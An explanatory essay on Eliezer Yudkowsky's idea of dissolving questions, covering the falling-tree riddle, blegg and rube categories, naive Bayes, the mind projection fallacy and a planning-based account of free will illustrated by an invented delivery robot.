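# Dissolving Questions Instead of Answering Them: Free Will, Wittgenstein and the Study of Agency in AI Alignment

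## What is the difference between answering a question and dissolving it?

To dissolve a question is to explain, step by step, the thinking that leads people to ask it, until nobody who follows the explanation feels there is anything left to answer. The phrase has this meaning mainly among readers of LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, who take it from Eliezer Yudkowsky's March 2008 essay *Dissolving the Question*. Philosophers, especially Ludwig Wittgenstein, had talked of making problems disappear long before, but Yudkowsky wants an explanation closer to the description of a computer program.

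Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which describes him as a founding researcher of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. His writing on free will grew out of an effort to teach reasoning. According to LessWrong's *history of less wrong*, his AI safety research was going more slowly than he wanted, so he began teaching the reasoning skills he thought the work required, hoping others would take it up. He did this on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that he and Robin Hanson began in November 2006. His posts became the initial material for LessWrong in February 2009. MIRI published the ordered collections of these posts, known as the Sequences, as a book in 2015.

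### An argument about a tree

An old riddle asks whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is around to hear it. Yudkowsky had written a dialogue about it a month earlier, in *Disputing Definitions*. Albert thinks the answer is obviously yes, because the trunk hits the ground, vibrations travel through the air, and the energy of the fall has to go somewhere. Barry thinks there is no sound if nobody hears anything. They trade insults, and then each declares his view true by definition. Albert points out that a computer stores a "sound file" whether or not anyone was in the room. They check Merriam-Webster, but it lists both pressure waves and the sensation of hearing as senses of the word, so they still disagree about whether there was a sound even though they agree about everything that happens in the forest.

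The obvious thing to do with such a question is to pick a side and defend it, as Albert and Barry do.

A more careful person defines the terms. If "sound" means vibrations, the tree makes one, and if it means an experience in somebody's brain, the tree doesn't. Yudkowsky calls this analysis essentially correct in *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*. In the dialogue, a visitor from fifteen minutes in the future advises each man to coin his own word, "alberzle" for the vibrations and "bargulum" for the experience. Barry can then say that the tree makes an alberzle but not a bargulum, and ask for the next question. Yudkowsky thinks this remedy ends a substantial fraction of disputes about categories, though not all of them.

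One can also argue that the question is empty. In a version of the parable on the Effective Altruism website, the two arguers walk into the forest after the tree has fallen. Both expect to find the trunk in the same place, and if they had left a recorder beside the tree, they would presumably expect the same recording too. If they expect the same result from every possible observation, they don't disagree about anything in the forest. Yudkowsky accepts this about the tree, but he objects that proving the question empty doesn't explain how two sensible people came to argue heatedly about it. Someone can also follow every step of the proof and still want to know whether the tree really made a sound.

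So perhaps one should explain the quarrel. Yudkowsky gives an example of a bad explanation. In it, people who called an argument meaningless looked as if they had conceded it and lost status, so humans now have an instinct to fight over the meanings of words. This might be true, but it treats the confusion as a single thing and gives only a reason for it to exist. Someone who fully believed it still couldn't describe what happens in Barry's mind between learning that no one was there and feeling sure that there was no sound.

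Yudkowsky wants that missing description to be given as a cognitive algorithm, meaning the procedure a mind carries out when it classifies, plans or judges, stated precisely enough for someone to follow step by step. For the tree, he proposes a small network in which a central unit, standing for the category "sound", can remain undetermined after every observable feature is settled. He calls this explaining *how* a confusion arises, as opposed to *why* it does, and he requires the explanation to break the confusion into smaller pieces that are not themselves confusing. The network meets this requirement because a unit that switches on or off is not confusing. An appeal to an instinct to argue about words does not meet it, because the instinct is nearly as puzzling as the argument it was supposed to explain.

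The essay reports no experiment, and Yudkowsky says that the network is a metaphor and that real neurobiology is surely far more complex. The network explanation is therefore not much better supported than the story about status. Its advantage is that it has parts, so someone who doubts it can say which part is wrong.

### The same moves with free will

*Dissolving the Question* uses the tree as practice for its main subject, free will, where philosophers have developed the same responses over centuries and the stakes are higher.

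The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) introduces the term as the standard name for "a significant kind of control over one's actions". What kind of control, and whether anyone has it, is the matter in dispute. Most of the modern dispute concerns determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* puts it more exactly. Let P be a complete description of the universe at some moment long ago, and let L be all the laws of nature. Determinism holds that P and L together entail one unique future. (This doesn't mean that anybody could predict it, since no human being knows P or could do the calculation.)

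The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives two separate reasons why determinism seems to threaten free will. If only one future is possible, it seems that nobody can act differently from how they do. And if the causes of every act reach back to before the person's birth, it seems that nobody is the ultimate source of their own acts. Compatibilists think free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists think it can't. Both views are about what is possible, so neither implies by itself that anyone is or isn't free. Incompatibilists who think that determinism is true, and that nobody is free, are called hard determinists. Those who think that determinism is false and that at least some people are free are called libertarians, a term unrelated here to the political doctrine.

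One can pick one of these sides, or one can define the terms. Thomas Hobbes took freedom to be the absence of obstacles to doing what one wants. On that definition determinism is harmless, because people whose wants are determined may still face no obstacle to acting on them. Critics such as Immanuel Kant and Thomas Reid held that this left out the freedom that mattered, because a free person must be able to will differently, as well as to act differently had they willed it. So far the two sides are using one word in two senses, as Albert and Barry did with "sound". But coining two new words would be less likely to end this dispute than theirs, because most philosophers think that moral responsibility depends on free will. The two sides care whether a thief deserves blame, and they would go on arguing about that in any vocabulary.

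Philosophers have also long called the question defective. John Locke thought the question of whether a man can will what he wills "needs no answer", because each act of will would then need another to determine it, and so on without end. Galen Strawson and others whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls pessimists argue that nobody could have free will in any kind of world. They argue that a choice is outside the person's control whether it is determined or settled by chance.

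Yudkowsky gives the same reply to all of these. Suppose Strawson is right that no one is free or could be. People still believe they are free. That belief is a psychological fact, and a philosopher who refutes free will hasn't explained what happens in the head of someone who feels free. Yudkowsky thinks a good refutation can even do harm, because winning feels like finishing, and admitting that something remains unexplained feels like conceding a point to the other side. He would rather people were comfortable saying that they can prove a view wrong but haven't finished, because they cannot yet draw the flowchart of the mistake.

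This is somewhat harsh on the philosophers, who mostly weren't trying to do psychology. Kant and Hobbes disagreed about what freedom is, and a perfect account of why people feel free would not obviously have shown either of them to be wrong. Yudkowsky's point still applies to anyone who hopes the argument will end the puzzlement.

An evolutionary explanation of the belief falls short in the same way as the story about status. Yudkowsky imagines someone proposing that hunter-gatherers who believed in free will took a more positive outlook on life and so had more descendants. He calls this "completely bogus", but even if it were true, it would explain only why the belief spread, not what having the belief consists of or which thoughts produce it. Similarly, knowing that eyes spread because animals that could see did better doesn't explain how a lens focuses light.

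Yudkowsky instead asked his readers, as homework, to write a "stack trace" of the mind as it produces the intuitions behind the free will debate. In programming, a stack trace lists the procedures that were running when a program failed, each with the procedure that called it, so that the programmer can follow the visible error back to the step that caused it. Here the visible error is the argument about free will. A trace might start with a woman deciding whether to take a job. It would have to identify which operation of her mind gives her the sense that both options are open, and which one makes a fixed future seem to take the decision away from her. The rules forbid arguing that free will exists or doesn't, that it is or isn't compatible with determinism, or that the question is ill-posed. They also forbid evolutionary explanations and the observation that belief in free will resembles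 a known bias. Three months later, in *Thou Art Physics*, Yudkowsky repeated the main point, that this task is different from arguing about whether free will exists.

He had called free will one of the easier conundrums, relatively speaking. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Free will*, he thought he could leave the problem as an exercise, but eventually found that he had to write out the whole solution himself. The solution depends on how a mind that is making a plan labels the options it is considering.

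### Explaining and explaining away

The next day, in *Righting a Wrong Question*, Yudkowsky recommended replacing "Why do I have free will?" with "Why do I think I have free will?" The second question is certain to have an answer, because the belief exists and something caused it, whether or not people have free will. The question may sound like a polite way of saying that they don't, but it doesn't assume that the belief is false.

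He tries the substitution on a belief that nobody finds mysterious by asking why he thinks he's wearing socks. He thinks so because he sees them, and he sees them because light bounced off the socks and reached his retina, which sent signals to his visual cortex. Tracing the belief's causes leads back to his wearing socks, which explains the belief. When a traveller in the desert mistakes a mirage for a lake, that belief also has a complete causal history, but the history contains no lake, so tracing it explains the lake away.

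Saying "I believe in free will because I have it" isn't enough to finish the homework. Yudkowsky argues that every link in the chain about the socks breaks down into smaller links that physics or biology can describe, so anyone who wants the same kind of ending for free will has to say what in the brain detects it and how the detector works. A commenter under the post objected that the chain about the socks skips the step in which the brain recognises a sock in a pattern of light, whatever the angle and even if the sock has holes in it. The commenter doubted that anybody could spell that step out. The objection seems right, and if so, Yudkowsky's model answer fails his own standard. Yet nobody doubts the socks as a result, which suggests that people can often tell where a trace will end well before it is complete.

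The distinction matters because people easily take any mechanistic explanation as a debunking. In *Explaining vs. Explaining Away*, Yudkowsky uses the example of John Keats, who complained in *Lamia* that philosophy would empty the mine of its gnomes and unweave the rainbow. There never were any gnomes, but the rainbow is still there, and people now know that it consists of light and water drops. Yudkowsky finds the same mistake in a standard objection to reductionism, the view that everything consists of the simple parts that physics describes. According to the objection, if reductionism were true, believing in it would be merely the result of moving molecules, and no one would have reason to listen to it. But the belief about the socks is also a result of moving molecules, and it's still a good belief because the socks are among its causes. Likewise, finding the mechanism behind the feeling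 of choosing freely doesn't by itself show that the feeling is mistaken.

Whether free will belongs with the rainbow or with the gnomes should therefore stay open until somebody has done the tracing. LessWrong's entry on free will leaves this open by defining free will as the sensation of having many possible choices, and one can hardly doubt that the sensation exists. Yudkowsky was less neutral. In *Wrong Questions*, he uses free will as an example of a question that nobody can answer on its own terms. He says you can recognize such a question because you cannot imagine any concrete state of the world that would answer it. By contrast, it is easy to imagine what Queen Elizabeth I might have been thinking when she woke on her fortieth birthday, even though nobody will ever find out. He asks what arrangement of physics, with or without chance, could amount to having free will, and expects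 the reader to be unable to imagine one.

Many philosophers can imagine what having free will would be like. David Hume thought that everyone who isn't a prisoner in chains has the liberty in question, which is a concrete enough state of affairs. Some libertarians say that a person, as a lasting thing and not as a series of events, directly causes their own choices. Many of their colleagues doubt that this is coherent, but its defenders evidently think they can conceive of it. So the sign works only for a reader who already finds both descriptions inadequate. Asking why people believe they have free will is safer, since Hume and the libertarian could both help trace the causes of that belief, and each could expect them to include the kind of free will he believes in.

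## How can a mind go on asking when every relevant fact is known?

About a month before he set the free will homework, Yudkowsky published an explanation of the argument about the tree that used an imaginary factory. In *Disguised Queries*, a new worker has to sort objects from a conveyor belt into two bins. Susan, the senior sorter, calls the blue eggs "bleggs" and the red cubes "rubes". The worker notices that bleggs are also furry, flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent. When a furry, flexible purple egg comes along, Susan counts it as a blegg. She explains why the objects are sorted only after a good deal of questioning. Bleggs contain vanadium and rubes contain palladium, and industry uses both.

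Whether to call an object a blegg depends on why one is asking, so a blegg can't be defined simply as an object that contains vanadium, with colour and fur as mere clues. About 2% of the objects that look like ordinary bleggs contain palladium. Such an object belongs in the rube bin because of its metal, but it will very probably glow in the dark, because nearly all bleggs do, nearly all rubes don't, and the palladium makes no noticeable difference to a blue egg's glow. A worker who asks "Is it a blegg?" to choose a bin should therefore answer no, while one who asks in order to predict whether it will glow should answer yes. Yudkowsky calls this a disguised query, a question about a category that stands in for a practical question. He suspects that people who argue over whether atheism is a religion really disagree about whether atheists reason any better than believers or are any less prone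 to violence, which a dictionary can't settle.

Now suppose the worker has checked everything. The object is blue, egg-shaped, furry, flexible and opaque, it glows, and it contains palladium. The worker has no practical reason left to ask whether it is a blegg, yet Yudkowsky thinks a person could still feel an urge to ask whether it *really* is one. He tries to explain that urge in *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*.

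### Two ways to store the same pattern

The explanation starts with how a mind might store what it has learned about the objects. Yudkowsky's *Neural Categories* compares two simple neural networks, in which connected units raise or lower one another's activity. Both networks have a unit for each of five features: colour, shape, texture, glow and metal.

One network links every feature to every other. It learns by Hebb's rule, which strengthens the connection between two units that are often active together. After enough blue eggs, activity in the colour unit raises activity in the shape unit, and vice versa. If the worker then finds a furry, reddish-purple egg, activity spreads back and forth among the units until it settles, with the units for glow and vanadium strongly active. The network has made the right sort of prediction, although none of its units stands for "blegg".

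The other network links each feature only to a central unit, which stands for the category. Activity flows from the features the worker has observed into the central unit, and then out to the remaining features.

A network with a central unit needs far fewer connections. Linking N features to each other takes N(N−1)/2 connections, while linking them all to a central unit takes only N. For five features that is 10 connections against 5, and for a hundred it is 4,950 against 100. The central unit also produces its prediction in one step, while the all-to-all network may oscillate or take a long time to settle, which would be a serious defect in an animal that has just seen a tiger. The all-to-all network can also count evidence twice, because predicting a glow makes it predict vanadium, which then strengthens its prediction of a glow.

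The network with a central unit needs fewer connections, but it can't record some exceptions that the all-to-all network can. With a strong negative connection from colour to glow, the all-to-all network can record that red objects never glow, even the furry ones that otherwise resemble bleggs. Yudkowsky suspects that people also miss such exceptions, and that a sorter could handle a hundred objects without noticing that the sea-blue ones never glow. He guesses that the brain, though complex, is closer to the network with a central unit.

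Once the worker has observed all five features, every unit in the all-to-all network has a fixed value, but the other network still has a central unit that no observation sets directly. Yudkowsky proposes that the urge to ask whether the object is really a blegg is how this unit feels to the mind that contains it. He thinks that even people who say of Pluto that "it depends on how you define 'planet'" have such minds, because they still treat the central unit's wiring as something to settle. Once a mind without the unit knew Pluto's orbit, shape and mass, it would feel that there was nothing more to ask.

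### A constructed example

In *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes*, Yudkowsky points out that the network with a central unit, given the right kind of units and weights, is mathematically equivalent to a standard statistical method called naive Bayes. The method assumes that once you know a thing's category, learning one of its features doesn't help you predict the others. This usually isn't quite true, but it makes the arithmetic very simple, because you multiply the odds by one factor for each observation.

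Suppose half of all objects are bleggs and half are rubes. With texture left out, there are four features. Suppose an object has each feature of its own class with probability 0.9 and each feature of the other class with probability 0.1. Every blegg-like feature then multiplies the odds of "blegg" by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and every rube-like feature divides them by 9. The worker examines a blue egg that contains palladium, then turns off the light.

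| Observation | Odds of blegg to rube | Probability of blegg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none yet | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| blue | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| egg-shaped | 81 to 1 | 0.988 |
| contains palladium | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| glows | 81 to 1 | 0.988 |

Before turning off the light, the worker can predict whether the object will glow. It is a blegg with probability 0.9, and bleggs glow with probability 0.9. It is a rube with probability 0.1, and rubes glow with probability 0.1. The probability of a glow is therefore 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. After the light goes off and the object glows, the worker has nothing left to observe. The central unit for the category was useful because it helped to predict unseen features, and none remain, but its value is still 0.988, as if there were a small chance of being wrong about something.

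Yudkowsky writes that the central unit's activation can still vary at this point, which is a little imprecise, because the four observations and the weights fix it at 0.988. It is open only in the sense that it falls short of a full yes or no and is not directly observed.

Different people can give the features different weights. Another sorter might rely far more on the metal, and give palladium a probability of 0.999 in rubes and 0.001 in bleggs. For this sorter, the same four observations give odds of 729 to 999 that the object is a blegg, a probability of only 0.42. The two sorters disagree about what the object is even though they agree about everything they can see, much like the two men arguing about the tree. This suggests that people should argue about objects whose odds are close to even, and not about a glowing blue egg with vanadium in it, which has odds of 6,561 to 1 of being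 a blegg. That fits the fact that people argue about Pluto and not about Jupiter.

### Mistaking a state of mind for a fact about the world

Whether the object is a blegg seems to the sorters to be a fact about the object, so they wouldn't describe their disagreement as one about weights. In the same way, somebody who looks at a green cup thinks that the cup is green, and doesn't think about the picture of it in their visual cortex. Yudkowsky thinks people cling to their intuitions because they don't notice that they are having them. When someone criticises an intuition, they reject the criticism because it conflicts with what they take to be a direct view of the world.

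The physicist E. T. Jaynes called this sort of error the mind projection fallacy, the mistake of treating a feature of one's own state of mind as a feature of the world. *Clearing Up Mysteries* (Jaynes 1989) compares it to a movie projector, which makes marks on a tiny strip of film look like real objects moving across a large screen. *Probability Theory as Logic* (Jaynes 1990) describes two forms. People may mistake something they imagined for a real property of nature, or take their own ignorance as a sign that nature itself is unsettled. A sorter who keeps wondering about the blegg arguably does both, by treating the category as a property of the object and the central unit's uncertainty as an unsettled fact about the object.

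Jaynes was mostly concerned with probability, and Yudkowsky explains his view with a coin in *Probability is in the Mind*. Somebody tells you that a coin is biased, but not which way or by how much. You flip it and cover it with your hand. A frequentist, who takes the probability of heads to be how often the coin would land heads in the long run, can't say it is one half, because that is the only value a biased coin rules out. Yudkowsky sides with Jaynes and says one half, because you have no more reason to expect heads than tails, and the coin under your hand has already landed one way or the other. In a second example, a coin-flipping machine gives half heads and half tails, and a robot with sharp eyes can watch the machine and predict each flip with 90% accuracy. It would be a mistake to ask whether the real probability is 50% or 90%, because you and the robot have different information.

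*Mind Projection Fallacy*, Yudkowsky's essay of March 2008, extends the idea beyond probability. One example is the alien on old science fiction magazine covers carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked what an alien would find attractive, because attractiveness seemed to be a property of the woman herself, like her height. Yudkowsky counts the dispute about sound as another case, and later treated possibility as a label in the mind too.

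But the coin example works well partly because ordinary coins are close to deterministic. *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* (Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni, 2025) defends a view of chance much like Yudkowsky's, though Herrmann grants in the comments that some versions of quantum theory make chance a basic part of the world. A commenter there argues that showing that probability exists in the mind doesn't show that there is none outside it. That seems right, and it applies to more than probability. The fallacy is inferring that something is in the world *because* it is in the mind, and the conclusion of that bad inference can still be true. Jaynes drew many of his examples from quantum theory, where he is most likely to have been wrong about the world.

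*Righting a Wrong Question* replaces "Why is it so?" with "Why do I think it is so?", which helps here because the new question doesn't assume that anyone has made a mistake. Instead of asking whether the object is really a blegg, the sorter can ask why there seems to be a further fact about it. There seems to be one because of a central unit whose value no observation sets directly. Colour, shape and glow raise that value, and the palladium lowers it. The sorter saw or measured all of these, and none of them is an extra property of being a blegg. As with the mirage, tracing the causes of the belief explains why the sorter holds it without turning up the further fact.

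The substitution is harder to make for some of the other questions he recommends it for, such as why anything exists. One commenter tried it and answered that there seems to be something because "I think I'm experiencing, well, something". When the question became why they thought so, the commenter could only reply that they actually were experiencing something, and wrote "argh!" Even if the belief has a cause, the person asking may be unable to find it.

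### When something really is hidden

The trace for the blegg gave that result because the central unit only summarised the features. A commenter on *Neural Categories* objected that categories are often not like this. Blueness, fur and an egg shape wouldn't go together so reliably by accident. Probably one physical process produces bleggs and another produces rubes, and then "Is it really a blegg?" means "Which process produced this object?" Someone who has examined every visible feature can still sensibly ask that. In the constructed example, the odds of 81 to 1 would then mean that about one in 82 glowing blue eggs containing palladium had come from the process that makes rubes. Living things are often like this. A cat's DNA causes most of the visible features that distinguish it from a dog, so a laboratory can determine whether an odd-looking animal is really a cat.

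Yudkowsky could accept all this and reply that the worker hadn't learned everything. The worker still didn't know where the object came from, and the question about the category was another disguised query. His essay on naive Bayes allows for both cases, since it says the central variable may be something we construct because we can't observe it.

This saves the mechanism but makes it less useful for diagnosis. A central unit that tracks a hidden cause and one that only summarises features would presumably feel the same from inside. So neither the sense that something is still open nor a good explanation of that sense shows whether there is anything left to find. Somebody who wants to dissolve a question also has to look for a hidden cause and fail to find one. Yudkowsky can stipulate that all the facts about his imaginary factory are known, but whether all the relevant facts about free will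 are known is part of the dispute.

People are quick to assume hidden causes. Psychologists call this psychological essentialism, which *Illusory Essences* defines as the belief that people discover certain categories instead of creating them, and the connected belief that something inside the members causes them to belong. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* recounts a study in which Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman told preschool children about a kangaroo adopted by goats and asked whether it would be good at hopping or climbing. The children consistently said hopping. They evidently thought that being a kangaroo was something inside the animal that the goats couldn't change.

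People can also believe in an essence without knowing what it is. Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony proposed that a concept contains a placeholder for the essence, which people fill with different beliefs in different cases. According to *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results*, people often take the essence of a hammer to be its purpose, and may take the essence of gold to be its material.

The placeholder closely resembles Yudkowsky's central unit but explains the leftover question differently. Yudkowsky attributes the question to the way a mind stores categories, whatever its owner believes, while an essentialist would attribute it to a belief that something about the object is still hidden. One could test this by teaching people an invented category, convincing them that its members have no features beyond the ones listed, and then showing them a mixed case. If they still felt that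 there was a fact about which category it *really* belonged to, the result would favor Yudkowsky's explanation, and if the feeling went away, it would favor the essentialist one. Yudkowsky offers no such test, and the hidden-cause objection makes the essentialist explanation quite attractive, because the assumption of a hidden cause is so often correct.

Essentialism, the idea that people think of things as having one fixed essence, also has difficulties. Chemists and laypeople think of water differently, and *Water Is and Is Not H2O* treats evidence of such flexibility as hard to reconcile with that idea.

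### Does the brain have central units?

Neuroscientists disagree about something close to the choice between Yudkowsky's two networks. Most accept that the brain spreads a concept over several regions of the cortex, but how it binds the parts into one concept is controversial, according to *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations* (Anand, Patterson and colleagues, 2024). On the "distributed-only" view, the linked regions are enough. The "hub-and-spoke" view adds a hub in the anterior temporal lobes, near the temples. *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown* describes a computational model in which such a hub combines an elephant's shape, colour, smell, movement and name.

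The best evidence for a hub comes from semantic dementia, a disease in which the anterior temporal lobes shrink. *A structural connectivity convergence zone in the ventral and anterior temporal lobes* explains that patients lose knowledge of concepts whichever sense they use, as one would expect if the disease had damaged a place where the senses come together. The same study found that the connection patterns of the rest of the temporal lobe converge on this area. But *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* lists researchers who put the hub somewhere else, others who think that sensory, motor and language regions are enough without one, and others who think that language is what lets people generalise.

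The hub, if there is one, serves elephants, hammers and everything else, while Yudkowsky's network has a unit for one particular distinction. Researchers have found something closer to his unit by recording from single neurons in patients undergoing surgery for epilepsy. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 314 of the recorded units each responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of those also responded to the written name of what the picture showed. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports that context didn't alter how such neurons responded. These "concept cells" are in the medial temporal lobe, however, and *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes them as building blocks of memory for events. It contrasts them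 with the more distributed way the cortex holds general knowledge, which would include knowing what a blegg is.

There may also be no single diagram that fits. Löhr (2023), in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, discusses the argument that the word "concept" covers three different things: a summary of typical features, a stock of remembered examples, and a theory of what makes a thing what it is. Yudkowsky's central unit best matches the summary.

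None of this refutes Yudkowsky's explanation, because the explanation doesn't depend on neurons. Any system that summarises features in a variable it can't observe may end up with a value for that variable that it has no further use for, as naive Bayes shows. The weak point is the step from having such a variable to feeling that a question is unanswered. A neuron that responds to both a picture and a name is some evidence that brains contain summaries, but Yudkowsky's claim that those summaries produce the feeling is still a conjecture.

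Years later, two people discussing *Neural Categories* in its comments concluded that the brain sometimes relies on a category to connect an object's features and sometimes doesn't. One of them had doubted that the brain had anything like a separate place for "blegg". The other replied that if you see a sliver of the label on a Coke can and guess what the hidden side looks like, you probably do it by first recognising a Coke can. But people also notice that a beat-up, hot-pink Mercedes is unusual, although no category ties together a car's colour, dents and make. If Yudkowsky is right, this second kind of knowledge should leave no question behind, and that seems to be the case. Somebody who has seen the paint, the dents and the badge doesn't go on wondering what the combination really is.

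## How is the question of free will dissolved?

Yudkowsky published his own solution to the homework in June 2008, in a series of posts that took him about ten days. LessWrong's *Free will (solution)* lists them in order, with a request that readers make a very serious effort to solve it themselves before reading any.

He first attempted this in January 1997, when he sent a mailing list a short "cognitive analysis" called *Free will: The Answer*. He argued that people think of a cause as something without which the effect wouldn't have happened. Without your thoughts you wouldn't have acted, so your thoughts caused the act, even in a deterministic world. People go wrong by imagining that the outcome is already written somewhere else, in a Book of God, and that their thoughts have to match it. This explains why determinism looks like coercion, but not why somebody making a decision feels that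 several actions are open. The 2008 posts use a simple kind of AI program to explain that feeling.

### "Me" against "Physics"

Before he got to the program, Yudkowsky addressed how our choices can control the future if physics determines it, a question his readers kept asking. He thinks the question seems compelling because of a picture in the back of people's minds, which he draws as a diagram in *Thou Art Physics*. One arrow runs from "Me" to "Future" and another from "Physics" to "Future". If physics fixes the future, the arrow from "Me" has no effect. Yudkowsky thinks this diagram affects which arguments seem reasonable, even though hardly anyone would defend it as a theory. He sees its influence in press releases in which researchers watch a brain during a decision and conclude that the brain, rather than the person, made the choice.

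The diagram is wrong because the person is part of the physics. Nobody wonders whether a hand or its fingers, thumb and palm picked up a cup, because anyone can see that the hand consists of them. Similarly, if someone said that your desires, plans and actions determine the future and you don't, you would notice that those are parts of you. The claim about the brain is wrong for the same reason, and a claim about quarks would be too. The mistake is harder to notice there because nobody can picture atoms making up a person.

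Yudkowsky also argues that choice, control and responsibility require at least some patches of determinism, a view he suggests calling "Requiredism". A person who plans and acts relies on wants leading to choices and choices leading to movements, which would be impossible in utter chaos. Readers of *Thou Art Physics* replied that most compatibilists had thought the same, and that the argument goes back at least to Hume. The argument also seems slightly overstated. Control needs reliable connections, but a connection that held 999 times in 1,000 would be reliable enough for most purposes without being deterministic.

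One reader granted that he was a subset of physics, but objected that his question had been about free will. His objection was fair, because removing the rivalry between "Me" and "Physics" shows that a person can be a cause in a deterministic world, but doesn't yet explain what it means to say that the person could have done something else.

### Why "already" is misleading

Someone can accept all this and still feel that the decision was made long ago. In *Timeless Control*, posted the next day, Yudkowsky describes what he thinks such a person is imagining. At 6:00 a.m., a Determinator writes down the choice you will make at 7:00 and, separately, whether the lamp will be on at 7:02. If the world worked like that, your choice would make no difference to the lamp.

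In deterministic physics, the state of the world at 6:00 leads to the state at 7:02 only by way of the state at 7:00, which includes you making up your mind. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two causal diagrams. In the correct one, arrows run from past to present to future, so if you hadn't dropped a glass of water, the water would have stayed in it. In the mistaken one, "Determinism" has one arrow to the past and another to the future, and no arrow joins the two, so anyone using it will conclude that the water would have spilled even if you hadn't dropped the glass. The future is equally fixed in both diagrams, so the fatalist's conclusion comes from the missing arrow.

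People also object that nobody can control the future without being able to change it. Yudkowsky replies that a lamp can change between 7:00 and 7:02, but the moment 7:02 itself never changes. If it did, it would have to be one way at first and another way later, which would require a second kind of time, whose own moments would be just as unchangeable. You can still change the future in the sense of making it differ from what would have happened if you had done nothing, as when you stop a rock that would otherwise have rolled to the bottom of a hill. In Yudkowsky's account, controlling the future means determining it in this way.

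He then applies the fatalist's reasoning to the past. Suppose you rescued three toddlers from a burning orphanage at 6:30. By 7:30 nothing can change that, but no one would deny you credit because you can no longer choose otherwise. He asks why a fixed future should take away your freedom if a fixed past doesn't. An incompatibilist can reply that your past choice is fixed because you made it, whereas determinism would fix your future choices through events before you were born. So the comparison helps with the worry that a settled future leaves you nothing to do, but not much with the worry about where your choices come from.

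All of this depends on statements about what would have happened, which nobody can observe. Yudkowsky admits this and says such statements aren't facts unless one counts them as mathematical properties of causal diagrams.

### What a planner marks as reachable

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, starts with a game in which players have to explain the word "could" without using it or its synonyms. It's easy to say what it means for there to be three apples on a table, and anyone can check. But it's hard to say which arrangement of particles makes it true that there *could* have been four, especially in a world that has apples and tables but no agents. Yudkowsky takes this as a clue that possibility, like probability, is part of the mind's map of the world.

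A commenter took up the challenge and described two tables, each with three apples on it. One was an ordinary table, and the other was wired to a pressure-sensitive detonator. The tables certainly differ physically, but the difference is in what would follow if somebody added another apple, and Yudkowsky's own explanation of "could" is about what would follow from actions.

He takes that explanation from some of the earliest AI systems, planners that were given a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions that each turned one state into another. One way to search for a plan, called forward chaining, is to build up a collection of the states that some sequence of actions leads to, labeling each one "reachable from START". The program has a plan once the goal gets the label. Reachability carries over from step to step, so a driver in San Jose who knows the road to San Francisco, and the road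 from there to Berkeley, can work out how to get to Berkeley before leaving home.

Yudkowsky thinks the human brain has an instinctive planner that labels states as reachable, and that this label feels like being able to reach them. When you look over a maze and notice a junction you know how to get to, it feels as though you could go there any time you wanted. A planner has to label its own basic actions as reachable from the start, because every other state gets the label through them. For example, you can break a window because you can throw a rock and the thrown rock would break it. If no action had the label to begin with, the planner would have nowhere to start its search.

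Planners also need a label for what they have ruled out. Yudkowsky illustrates this with three boards, each with 24 cells to cover with 12 dominoes. Trying placements on the first board could take a long time. It is quicker to colour the cells grey and yellow so that every domino must cover one of each, and then count the colours. Only the third board has equal numbers of grey and yellow cells, so the other two cannot be covered and there is no need to try. Physical impossibility is an even better reason to stop looking, so an engineer who wants to do without gasoline should work on batteries rather than perpetual motion machines.

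In Yudkowsky's view, the problem of free will arises when these two labels conflict. People hear that the world is deterministic and take this to mean that "all actions except one are impossible". This labels nearly every action as ruled out, while the same planner has labeled every action as reachable. Because neither label feels like a label, the conflict seems to be a contradiction in the world.

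The computer scientist John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had already tried to explain free will through planning. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2002) describes a deterministic mechanism that first works out the possible actions and their consequences, then picks the one whose consequences it prefers. He thinks the sensation of free will arises partly because people can introspect on the stage between identifying their choices and picking one. Yudkowsky's planner has the same two stages, but he identifies the feeling with the label that marks an action as possible.

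### A planner on a loading dock

A constructed example shows how the labels work. A delivery robot on a loading dock has to fetch a parcel from the ground below. It has two actions. DROP rolls it off the edge, which gets it to the parcel in 2 seconds but breaks its axle. RAMP sends it down the ramp, which takes 40 seconds and does no damage. The robot ranks any undamaged outcome above any damaged one, and ranks the faster outcome first if the damage is the same. Nothing in its program is random.

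| Line | What the program does | What the program has settled about its output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | reads the sensors: robot on the dock, parcel below | nothing |
| 2 | marks DROP and RAMP as reachable | it is DROP or RAMP |
| 3 | supposes the output is DROP: at the parcel in 2 seconds, axle broken | it is DROP or RAMP |
| 4 | supposes the output is RAMP: at the parcel in 40 seconds, axle intact | it is DROP or RAMP |
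| 5 | compares the two results by the ranking | RAMP ranks higher |
| 6 | returns RAMP | it is RAMP |

If the program also printed a description of its own state in English, an accurate description after line 2 would be "I could drop, and I could take the ramp." After line 4 it could add where each action would lead. If somebody then asked which action it was going to take, the only accurate reply would be that there was no answer yet. The program has no quicker way to get the answer than to run lines 5 and 6, and running them is deciding. Yudkowsky describes lines 3 and 4 as "Suppose the output of this algorithm were action A", and calls this the proper meaning of "could" in "I could do either X or Y". He later built a theory of decisions around this idea.

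An engineer looking at the same run from outside, with the code and the sensor readings, can work out before switching the robot on that it will return RAMP. Given this program and this dock, it will do so every time and can't return DROP. Yet running line 3 is a real event in the robot's processor, and it helps cause the output. If the engineer puts a thick foam mat below the dock and the sensors detect it, line 3 will give "2 seconds, axle intact", and the same program will return DROP.

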